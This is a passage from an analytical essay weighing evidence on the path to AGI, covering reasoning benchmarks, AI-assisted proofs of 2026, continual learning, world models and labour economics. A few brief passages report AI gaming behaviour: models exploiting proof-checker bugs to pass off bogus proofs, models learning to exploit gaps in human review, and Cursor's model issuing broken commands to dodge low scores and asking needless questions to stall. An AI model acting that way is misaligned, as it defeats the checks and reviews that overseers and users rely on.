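Other methods can solve some of these puzzles too. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a solver that has no neural network and searches for short programs that fit the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a few thousandths of a cent each. When they combined it with the best neural entry of 2025, the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, more than either did alone. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on only ARC puzzles. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1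 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. A system can evidently solve many of the easier puzzles without being pretrained on web text, but both results are far below those of current large pretrained models.

### Composition

Composition is the ability to combine known parts in new ways. Someone who knows what "walk twice" means and then learns the verb "jump" can follow the instruction "jump twice" immediately. Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, trained the networks of the time on commands like these. The training data included other verbs in many combinations but "jump" only by itself. When commands combined "jump" with other words, the networks got about 1% right.

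In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) gave the same kind of commands to a language model, along with 14 worked examples of how to break a long command into shorter ones. The model got at least 99% right, even on long commands, where ordinary chain-of-thought prompting had got only 16%. This suggests that the model could compose as long as it worked piece by piece. It may have seen this public test in training, but memory alone would not explain why the style of prompt mattered so much.

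Reasoning models now work in this way without special instructions, and they combine techniques from several fields to solve research problems in mathematics. Deep learning may still lack robustness. Chollet cites a riddle that asks how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters. The answer is *M* + 1. Models that answered correctly for commonly used numbers made mistakes when the numbers changed. The blogger Jay Kruer, in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* (September 2026), argues that small changes to a familiar task can still make a model fail outright, but he gives no measurements.

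### Long chains of reasoning

*Math is hard* (Marcus, 2023) bases a similar argument on multiplication. It discusses a model trained on 50 million arithmetic problems, which multiplied five-digit numbers correctly 85% of the time and became less accurate as the numbers grew. OpenAI's general-purpose models scored below 7%. A pocket calculator is always right because it follows an algorithm, and Marcus argued that a language model never learns one. A model can now avoid such errors by writing out the working or using a calculator, and GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics on the ten-ability test.

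*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, reports the best-known experiment on long reasoning. It tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that could be made harder one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the solver moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the *n* − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023, and fifteen take 32,767.

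Models without a long chain of thought matched or beat the reasoning models on easy puzzles. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but every model scored zero on puzzles beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limit. They failed at about the same size even when the prompt contained the algorithm for solving the puzzle.

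Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). He pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three have no solution, yet the test counted each of these as a failure by the model. He also argued that the models ran out of space to write their answers. If a move takes about ten tokens to write, a solution for fifteen disks needs more than 300,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. When he asked for a short program that prints the moves, the models wrote a correct one.

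The objection about unsolvable puzzles is clearly right. The objection about space explains the failures at fifteen disks, but the models were already failing at about ten, which need only about 10,000 tokens. Small error rates are a better explanation. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has a 36% chance of completing the 1,023 moves for ten disks without a mistake, and practically no chance of completing the 32,767 for fifteen. People would do badly too, since fifteen disks would take nine hours at one move a second.

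Errors of this kind can be corrected. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They told a small language model the strategy, asked it for one move at a time and took a vote among several answers at each step. Shojaee and colleagues had found a real weakness of models working alone in a single long text, not a limit on how far language models can reason. Soon after their paper, reasoning models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes.

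### Novelty

ARC-AGI-3 is the most direct test of whether an AI can cope with the unfamiliar. The player enters a game without instructions and has to work out what each action does and what counts as winning, and plan how to win. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organization's staff revised or dropped any game that proved too hard for people. The frequently quoted human score of 100% means that at least two people beat each game independently, not that a typical person beats them all.

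The best AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, partly because of the test software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high in July when the software preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

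GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score in September. ARC Prize observed that it wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves. It had built an explanatory model by acting and observing the results, which is relevant to three of the questions that divided Cremer's experts. With the standard software, Astra scored 38.6% for $48,000 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,000 at maximum effort. The maximum-effort run cost less because Astra reasoned more and so needed fewer actions.

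Chollet's prediction that language models would fail at unfamiliar problems, even simple ones, is therefore false for problems of this type. But the games have few rules, change only when the player acts, and show the effect of each action immediately. A new employee has vaguer goals and may learn only months later that a decision was bad.

### Contamination

A high score means little if the model has seen the answers. Test questions and their solutions often end up on the web and then in training data, a problem researchers call contamination. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of programming ability, shows how contamination can ruin a test. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model solves a problem if its code change passes the project's own tests. Programmers had already fixed these problems in public, so a model could have trained on the fixes.

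In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The leaked answers raise scores and the faulty tests lower them, so a particular score is hard to interpret.

The ARC contest keeps its questions secret, which helps keep them out of training data. Developers can still train a model on thousands of similar puzzles, which may raise its score without making it better at anything else. A proof of an open problem is stronger evidence of reasoning, because the training data can't contain a proof that nobody has found. The data may well contain every technique the proof uses, but a mathematician who proves a new theorem may also have learned every technique from others.

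### The mathematics of 2026

AI systems proved many new theorems in 2026, with very different amounts of human help. People gave the least guidance for the results OpenAI released on October 6, which were 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on more than 370 problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. The model thus made progress on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

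The human contribution to the Navier–Stokes result is harder to determine. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the prize problem is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's proof shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

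Mathematicians had already developed a promising approach. In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, Terence Tao (2026) credits Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with work that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster extended to several related equations. The method starts with a known flow and repeatedly adds small, fine ripples. Tao explained on social media that the larger motions amplify each set of ripples exponentially, so that it dominates the flow by the time the next set is added.

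Alpöge and Buckmaster also used AI heavily. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen the work. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes the debate that followed over how to divide the credit between people and machines. If Buckmaster is right, the agents had a valuable hint about where to look, but they still had to find a proof that had not been published.

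On November 20 Alpöge and Buckmaster released a readable but incomplete write-up of a proof that blowup can occur without an outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked that day's results by how well people had digested them. The Euler proof ranked first because the three mathematicians had written it out for human readers.

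The Riemann hypothesis came last in Tao's ranking. It concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread, and had been open since 1859. The chance that a number near *x* is prime is about 1/ln *x*. Adding up these chances for every number to one million predicts about 78,628 primes, and the true count is 78,498, a difference of 130. The hypothesis implies that this difference never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 here.

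Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his account of the work. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to a similar setting for the real problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof adapts an older argument that relies on a tool with no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, and Claude's contributions included a key detail of the substitute for that tool. The steps he listed began on October 6, with a result that OpenAI announced, and ended on November 16.

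He published the proof only as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Andrew Sutherland (2026) confirmed that all 175,187 files compile and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day after its release. They used several independently written checkers so that a bug in one could not let a false proof through.

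That precaution was taken because AI tools had found a number of bugs in proof checkers earlier in the year, and Kruer writes that such bugs have allowed language models to pass off bogus proofs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he has seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean only when somebody asked it to. He built one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof in response to the bugs, and he proved that checker correct.

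### Marcus and Aaronson on the Riemann proof

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it is a sign of AGI. He thinks current AI could not have found the proof without the exceptional mathematician who guided it for months. He also stresses that the proof depended heavily on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people spent years writing. Medicine and business have nothing similar. He compares the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's computer Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which relied on brute force and didn't carry over to much else.

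Marcus is right about the guidance in this case. The October manuscripts show that AI doesn't always need guidance, although those problems were less famous and the model made no progress on most of them. His comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while the language models that prove theorems also write software and operate computers. His remark about Lean is stronger, because a neural network working with a proof checker is the kind of neurosymbolic system he favours. But people and a neural network found the steps that Lean checked.

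The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, took the news as a warning against confident predictions about what AI can't do. His title mocks "stochastic parrots", a 2021 phrase that dismissed language models as machines for stitching words together without regard to meaning. Before the Lean community had checked the proof, he bet that it would stand. Up to then, nobody had needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed.

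Marcus and Aaronson agree on more than their tone suggests. Both value the proof checker, and neither thinks mathematicians have learned much from the proof yet. Aaronson expects them to need years to extract its ideas. That delay matters little to the question of what a machine can do, since the proof is correct whether or not anyone has understood it. They disagree mainly about whether such success will spread to other kinds of work.

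### Tasks that are hard to check

The main remaining sceptical argument is that AI succeeds where a program can check the answer. Suppose a model solves a problem on one attempt in ten. If it makes 50 attempts, it has a 99.5% chance of at least one success, which a reliable checker will identify. Without a checker, there is no reliable way to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Checkers also supply the scores for reinforcement learning.

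Kruer calls pure mathematics the best possible case for AI agents, because a theorem's statement already specifies the task exactly and experts have examined famous statements for decades. Most work has no such specification, and writing one can take more effort than doing the work. Kruer notes that chip projects typically employ about three times as many engineers to specify and validate a design as to create it. Human review is the usual alternative, but people can't read as fast as AI can write. They also miss things, and a model trained to win their approval may learn to exploit what they miss.

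In March 2026 a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering), which tried to estimate the size of the gap. The researcher put the time horizon at somewhere between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. That was around 20 times as long as on METR's mixture of tasks, rather than the expected factor of about four. The estimate is rough and comes from one person's experience, but the trials behind it are informative.

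In two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years, AI agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. They wrote tests, ran them and kept fixing whatever failed, so they could usually recover from their mistakes. The same agents made at most about a week's progress on a hard problem in AI research, even though its results were easy to check. They were poor at finding good ideas and at choosing which to pursue. The author judged that these abilities were improving considerably more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks.

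In the same analysis, AI does far better on tasks it can check as it works than on tasks that only its developers can grade during training. Performance appears to drop much less between developer-graded tasks and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If so, AI's main weakness is failing to notice its mistakes as it works, and more graded training tasks would not be enough to fix it.

There is less evidence about work that calls for judgement, because it is hard to grade and therefore hard to test. The existing evidence, such as the reviews of AI work by software maintainers and by Epoch AI, mostly favours the sceptics, but a case from November points the other way. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. A colleague posted it on the day of Alpöge's announcement,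 and within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it. The models were criticizing an argument in ordinary mathematical prose, which no proof checker could read.

Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that success depends on testing but doesn't find this reassuring. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. The Redwood analysis is more doubtful about improving AI this way, because most research at AI companies needs either expensive experiments or good judgement about which experiments to run, and only a small part is as easy to check as a proof.

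## Can these systems learn on the job and act in the physical world?

Some researchers who accept that current models can reason still doubt that these models are on the way to AGI. A new employee keeps getting better at the job for months, but a model's weights are the same on its hundredth day of work as on its first. The models have also learned about the physical world largely from people's descriptions of it.

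### Why the weights stay fixed

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after training ends. Developers could update a model's weights after every conversation, but a simple update damages what the model has already learned, because the same weights contribute to many answers.

A toy network with two weights shows the problem. Suppose its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and both weights are 1, so it correctly outputs 2 for the input (1, 1). It then has to learn that the input (1, 0) should give 3. That output depends only on *w*₁, so training raises *w*₁ to 3. The network now gets (1, 0) right, but it outputs 4 for (1, 1) instead of 2.

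Researchers have known about this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989 (*Continual Learning Exam*, 2026). Weights of 3 and −1 would get both answers right, but training must use both examples to find them. Developers therefore mix old data into their updates and release the result as a new version.

Companies have other reasons to keep the weights fixed. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, notes that malicious users could easily teach a constantly updating model to be racist. It also quotes the computer scientist Yejin Choi, who warned that earlier safety tests might not be valid for a model that keeps changing.

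### What notes can replace

Current systems compensate for fixed weights mainly by giving the model more input. Several models accept one to two million tokens, and two million tokens is about 25 novels. With retrieval, a program searches a document collection and adds relevant documents to the input. Agents also write notes for themselves. Developers can train a small set of extra weights on top of the frozen ones, which works for modest changes but not for large new skills.

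The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that these substitutes are inadequate in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools to edit transcripts and pick out clips, and rated the models five out of ten at such tasks. After he had rewritten several of a model's paragraphs in a session, it began to make good suggestions, but it lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. Summaries didn't reliably preserve what a model had learned either. For example, a coding agent would undo a hard-won improvement because its summary left out the reason for the change.

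Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions. No one would learn to play that way. The comparison works well for skills that people can't put into words. It is less convincing for office work, where employees routinely use documents to hand over work, and where the next "student" is an identical copy of a model that already has most of the skill.

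GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories on the ten-ability test by Hendrycks and colleagues, who consider long context windows a workaround that hides this gap. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a forum post, presents the opposing argument that good enough notes and retrieval might serve every practical purpose, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping wings. That argument is sound if AGI is defined by what a system can do, and the question is then how much the notes help.

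*Learning on the Job* (2026) measured this with Mistral Large, a language model whose weights stayed frozen. Without memory, the model succeeded on 6.4% of attempts. Notes from its own experience raised this to 10.3%, and notes from instruction raised it to 17.0%. With notes built up by a different model, Sonnet, it reached 28.9%, so much of the difficulty evidently lay in writing useful notes. But Sonnet's notes may have contained something close to worked solutions, which would help less with a new kind of task.

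The *Continual Learning Exam* tests stronger models on 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. In one task, a team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent first lists the later bug fixes that affect the team's chips, then uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter. It then adapts the fixes, gets the result through a security review, and writes a notice for customers. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's coding harness, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. It could keep notes from one task to the next, and it received feedback and a second try after a failure.

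These scores depend on more than learning. An agent passes a level only if it satisfies every item on a checklist, which averages 27 items. An agent that got each item right 97% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 44% of levels even if it had nothing to learn. Failing one level also ends the task, and the remaining levels count as failures. The results show that sustained professional work is still difficult for these systems, but not how much of the difficulty comes from poor memory.

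### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks the problem starts with what language models learn from. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that they learn what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent needs to learn what will happen. An agent that predicts events can compare each prediction with the outcome and correct itself. He said a language model has no goal in the world and does not change when something unexpected happens.

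Patel replied that reinforcement learning already gives models goals, such as solving difficult math problems. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case because its rules are known, while an agent has to learn the consequences of acting in the world. His criticism fits pretraining better than reinforcement learning, which adjusts a coding agent's weights according to whether its programs work. But this usually stops when the company releases the model, so his point about surprise still applies to most models in use.

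Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, they base their case on what they call the big world hypothesis. The world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains many other agents, so whatever an agent knows is a rough approximation that it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. More training before release can't remove this need, and neither can a simulator, which is much simpler than the world.

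This is a good reason to want continual learning, but it doesn't show that the learning has to happen in the weights. Sutton also said that the field had no examples of a system that learned a model of its world and then planned with it, but DeepMind's MuZero did so for chess, Go and video games in 2019, and GPT-6 Astra did much the same in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Javed made the narrower claim that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered for itself. The shorthand Astra invented for those games is close to a counterexample.

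Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". His remedy gives every weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives. It also keeps adding new units with random weights, because a network gradually loses the variety it started with. Sutton and his colleagues published experiments on the second idea in *Nature* in 2024, but these tested whether networks could keep learning new tasks, not whether they remembered old ones. The cure for forgetting has yet to be demonstrated at scale. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch to use these methods, but that model would still be a deep neural network.

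### Changing the weights after release

Some companies already update models from live use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model on users' responses to the model's output and can release a new version every five hours. According to a summary on daily.dev, the model's edits became 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The model also learned bad habits, sometimes issuing broken commands to avoid a low score or asking needless questions to delay an edit.

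Javed accepts that this is continual learning but considers it inefficient. Cursor avoids forgetting by pooling data from many users, but most jobs offer only a single stream of experience. Pooling also means that one person who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with all the other users.

A model can also edit its own weights. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) describes an experiment by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a model with 27 billion weights examined its own failures on math problems. It found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished finished answers from those that had run out of space, and it edited its weights to weaken that pattern. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks the work could come to be seen as a turning point.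 But the edit corrected a habit and gave the model no new knowledge, so this is still far from learning a job.

Google has tried building memory into the network. In its Titans design, a small module updates its own weights when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. In a later design, Nested Learning, some layers change quickly and others slowly. The publication Transformer reports that the largest model tested had 1.3 billion weights, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said that Nested Learning was probably just making the model "forget a little bit less".

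Work in 2026 has produced partial methods, none of which yet lets a leading model learn a job the way a person does. But Titans, Nested Learning and Cursor's updates all train neural networks, so this looks like a gap in current systems rather than a proven limit of deep learning.

### LeCun's calculation

Yann LeCun's objection concerns the kind of data the models receive. In late 2025 he left Meta to found AMI, a company that builds world models. He compares the text used to train a large language model with what a four-year-old has seen, in an interview quoted by 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*:

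- Text: 20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes.
- Vision: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes a second = 115 terabytes.

LeCun estimates that a child's eyes deliver about 100 terabytes of data in four years, as much as nearly all the public text on the internet. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The arithmetic is right, and the figure for vision is reasonable. In 2006, Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated from recordings of guinea-pig retinas that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, which is 2.5 megabytes a second for two eyes.

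But the conclusion doesn't follow from the totals. If the two amounts are equal, a shortage of data can't be holding the language model back. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) records an earlier version of the calculation, which assumed ten times as much data from each nerve fibre and gave the child 50 times as much data as the model. LeCun drew the same lesson from that version, so his argument seems to depend on the content of the data rather than the amount.

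Raw bytes are also a poor measure of content. Someone who looks at a wall for an hour receives about 7 gigabytes through the eyes and learns almost nothing, while a physics textbook, which can teach far more, takes up about a megabyte. LeCun replies that repetition in video is useful because a system that learns by predicting needs regularities. He is right, but the repetition also makes the useful information in video much smaller than the byte count.

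A more serious problem for the calculation is that people blind from birth receive none of the 115 terabytes and still develop general intelligence. In *Language and Experience* (1985), the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman describe a blind three-year-old who raised her hands when told to "look up", whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their heads back. She had worked out a sensible meaning for "look" through touch. General intelligence therefore doesn't require a large volume of visual data, but blind children hear, touch things and move around, so their case doesn't show that text alone is enough.

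LeCun's point about content has some experimental support. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) describes a language model trained on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi journeys. It gave reasonable routes but did badly when it had to make a detour, apparently because it had no accurate map of the streets.

The argument also applies to fewer systems now that developers train many models on images and video as well as text. World Labs' *Atlas* (September 2026) introduced a model that the company trained from scratch on text, images, video and three-dimensional scenes. The model can generate a minute of video while keeping the scene consistent, and World Labs says its performance improves with more computation.

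### Predicting in an abstract space

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) explains why LeCun also doubts that predicting video in full detail is the right approach. Nobody can predict how every leaf on a tree will move, and a system that tries uses most of its computation on things that don't matter.

His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder network turns the current camera image into a list of numbers that summarizes it. A second network takes that summary and a proposed action, and predicts the summary of the next scene. Training reduces the difference between the predicted summary and the actual one, so the system can ignore the leaves and keep track of the car. To plan, the system predicts the summary that each of many action sequences would lead to, and picks the sequence that ends closest to its goal.

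If the encoder gave every scene the same summary, every prediction would be perfect but the system would be useless, so training has to prevent this. Randall Balestriero, who has worked with LeCun on earlier JEPA research, does so in *LeWAM* (2026) by requiring the summaries to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution. The system's success rate was 89.7% on tasks that involve touching and pushing objects, up from 28.6% for earlier JEPAs, and 46.2% on tasks with many steps, up from 10.9%. When it learned by imitating demonstrations, however, it was only competitive with established methods.

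Meta's V-JEPA 2, released while LeCun still worked there, is the best-known earlier demonstration. It learned from over a million hours of video and then 62 hours of robot recordings. It then succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up unfamiliar objects and put them down in new settings.

AMI itself has raised $1.03 billion but has shown little so far. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from LeCun's circle in May supported the aim of JEPA but found current models brittle. In September, AMI's vice president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). The published results make JEPA a promising method for robots, but they don't show that it can reach general intelligence or that other methods can't.

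### How much practice does a learner need?

LeCun has often pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours. At an average of 30 miles an hour, fifty hours of practice covers 1,500 miles. By 2021, cars from Waymo, Google's sister company, had driven 20 million miles on public roads, about 13,000 times as far, and another 20 billion miles in simulation.

The gap between the teenager and Waymo is real, but its size depends heavily on what one counts. The comparison leaves out the teenager's childhood. A 16-year-old has spent roughly 90,000 waking hours learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. Waymo's 20 million road miles amount to about 670,000 hours, only seven or eight times as many. Including the simulated miles raises the ratio to more than 7,000. Waymo also didn't use every mile for training, and it had to meet a higher standard than teenagers,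 who crash more often than other drivers.

Deep learning systems also use far more data or practice than people do to learn other skills. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a Wellesley College website, calculates that a child hears at most 105 million words in four years. A model that trains on 20 trillion tokens gets more than 100,000 times as much language, although it also learns far more facts than a four-year-old. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 system for the board game Go, played 196 million games against itself. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) calculates that a person would need 44,750 years to play that many at two hours a game. DeepMind's AlphaStar practised the video game StarCraft II for the equivalent of 200 years, but early versions still couldn't cope with unfamiliar maps, which even weak human players handle without difficulty.

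One reply is that people benefit from hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which should count as training. This is partly right, since a foal can stand and walk within hours of birth, so its brain must come with a good deal already in place. But the human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes, while the weights of a large language model take up hundreds of gigabytes or more. The genome is too small to hold a comparable store of detailed knowledge. Evolution is more like the work of the engineers who design a network and choose how it learns. Counting it as training narrows the gap but doesn't explain how people so quickly learn skills too recent to have evolved, such as driving and algebra.

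Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This weakness may hardly matter for a skill that millions of customers want, because a company can pay for the training once and copy the result to every car. It matters much more for continual learning, where each workplace is different and offers only a few examples to learn from.

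### Driverless cars and household robots

Self-driving cars have made the most progress. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. The company's researchers compared the first 56.7 million of those miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. The cars worked only in selected areas that Waymo had mapped in detail, and they could get advice from remote staff, so they didn't match a person's ability to drive almost anywhere.

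Home robots are much further behind. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid robot, and planned to have remote human operators guide it through chores it hadn't learned. Homes are difficult for robots because each one is laid out differently and the robot has to handle soft, fragile and slippery things.

Researchers hope to solve this with robot foundation models, large networks trained on data from many robots and tasks. Physical Intelligence released π0.5, a model of this kind, in 2025. Robots running it could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though they often made mistakes. Its training included only about 400 hours of mobile robots doing such chores, in around a hundred homes. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including web text and images, and other kinds of robots.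 This is evidence that knowledge from the web can reduce the amount of physical practice a robot needs.

The lag in robotics wouldn't stop a system from counting as a Competent AGI on DeepMind's levels, but it would rule out Replacement AI.

All of these systems rely on deep learning. Physical Intelligence built π0.5 on a network that Google had pretrained on images and text. Waymo's cars use neural networks to recognize what is around them, predict how it will move and plan a route through it. In 2025 the company said that one part of its main driving model drew on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. Waymo also uses detailed maps and separate safety checks, so its cars don't rely on training alone. JEPA consists of neural networks too, so LeCun is objecting to text as the main source of knowledge and to predicting every token or pixel, not to deep learning. His argument does count against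 the current paradigm if text is essential to it. But robots that start from pretrained models of images and text suggest that developers can add physical experience to the existing approach without starting again.

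## Could AGI arrive without displacing human labour?

A machine that matched people at every cognitive task could do most office work, but people might still keep well-paid jobs. Machines might be more valuable in other uses, they might be unable to do some essential tasks, employers might adopt them slowly, or customers might prefer to deal with a person. Most economists who model AGI assume that it can also do physical work, so their results apply to a more capable machine than this one.

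### Comparative advantage

Noah Smith makes the best-known optimistic case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 essay republished in 2026. His argument rests on comparative advantage, which economists developed to explain trade between countries. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less by doing that task than another producer would.

Suppose AI is better than a person at both medicine and engineering. The $100 figure below is an assumption, and the other figures are Smith's.

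| | Value of an hour of medicine | Value of an hour of engineering |
|---|---|---|
| AI, using one block of computing power | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Person | $200 | $100 |

With only one block of computing power, the AI can't do both jobs at once. If the AI works as the engineer and the person as the doctor, they produce $2,200 an hour in total. If they swap jobs, they produce $1,100. So the owner of the computing power rents it to an engineering firm, and the person sees the patients, even though the AI would be five times as good at it.

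The person keeps the job because computing power is scarce and people can work without it. Smith accepts that the argument is weaker for resources that people and AI both need. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but once there were cars, the land and labour used to keep them were worth more in other uses. Demand from AI could likewise raise the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. Smith therefore claims only that well-paid work could survive, and he favours limits on how much land and energy data centres may use.

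### When computing power becomes cheap

In the same example, wages could fall if companies built so many chips that they ran out of good engineering projects, and one more block earned only $50 an hour in engineering. Owners would move computing power into medicine until an hour of AI medicine also sold for $50. The human doctor is a fifth as productive as the AI, so she would earn $10 an hour. As an engineer, she is a twentieth as productive and would earn $2.50. She would still have work and a comparative advantage in medicine, but her pay would have fallen by 95%.

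Goods made by AI would be cheaper, so $10 might buy more than it does now, but land and energy might not get cheaper. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Matthew Barnett argues that although comparative advantage shows that both sides gain from trade, wages could still be too low to buy enough food.

Smith replies that computing power can never become cheap enough to defeat his argument. More AI makes society richer, richer people want more of what AI produces, and so the value lost by diverting AI from its best use keeps rising. He confuses the value of all AI work with the value of one more unit of computing power, which sets the doctor's wage. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do all work. As computing power grows, the value of an extra unit falls and then settles at a constant level above zero. If AI also speeds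 up invention, each unit becomes more productive and wages can rise, but more slowly than output.

The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. In the original example, replacing the doctor for an hour costs $400 for a fifth of a block of computing power. If that cost fell at the same rate, it would drop below the $200 she produces in a little over three months.

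On the other hand, Epoch AI estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once if the agents used leading models. Working day and night, those agents would put in as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time workers, compared with a world workforce of roughly 3.5 billion. The comparison is rough, because agents work at a different speed from people and the same chips could run billions of agents on smaller models. Still, computing power could plausibly remain scarce for some years after AGI arrives, and Smith's argument would have some force during that time.

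### Tasks that only people can do

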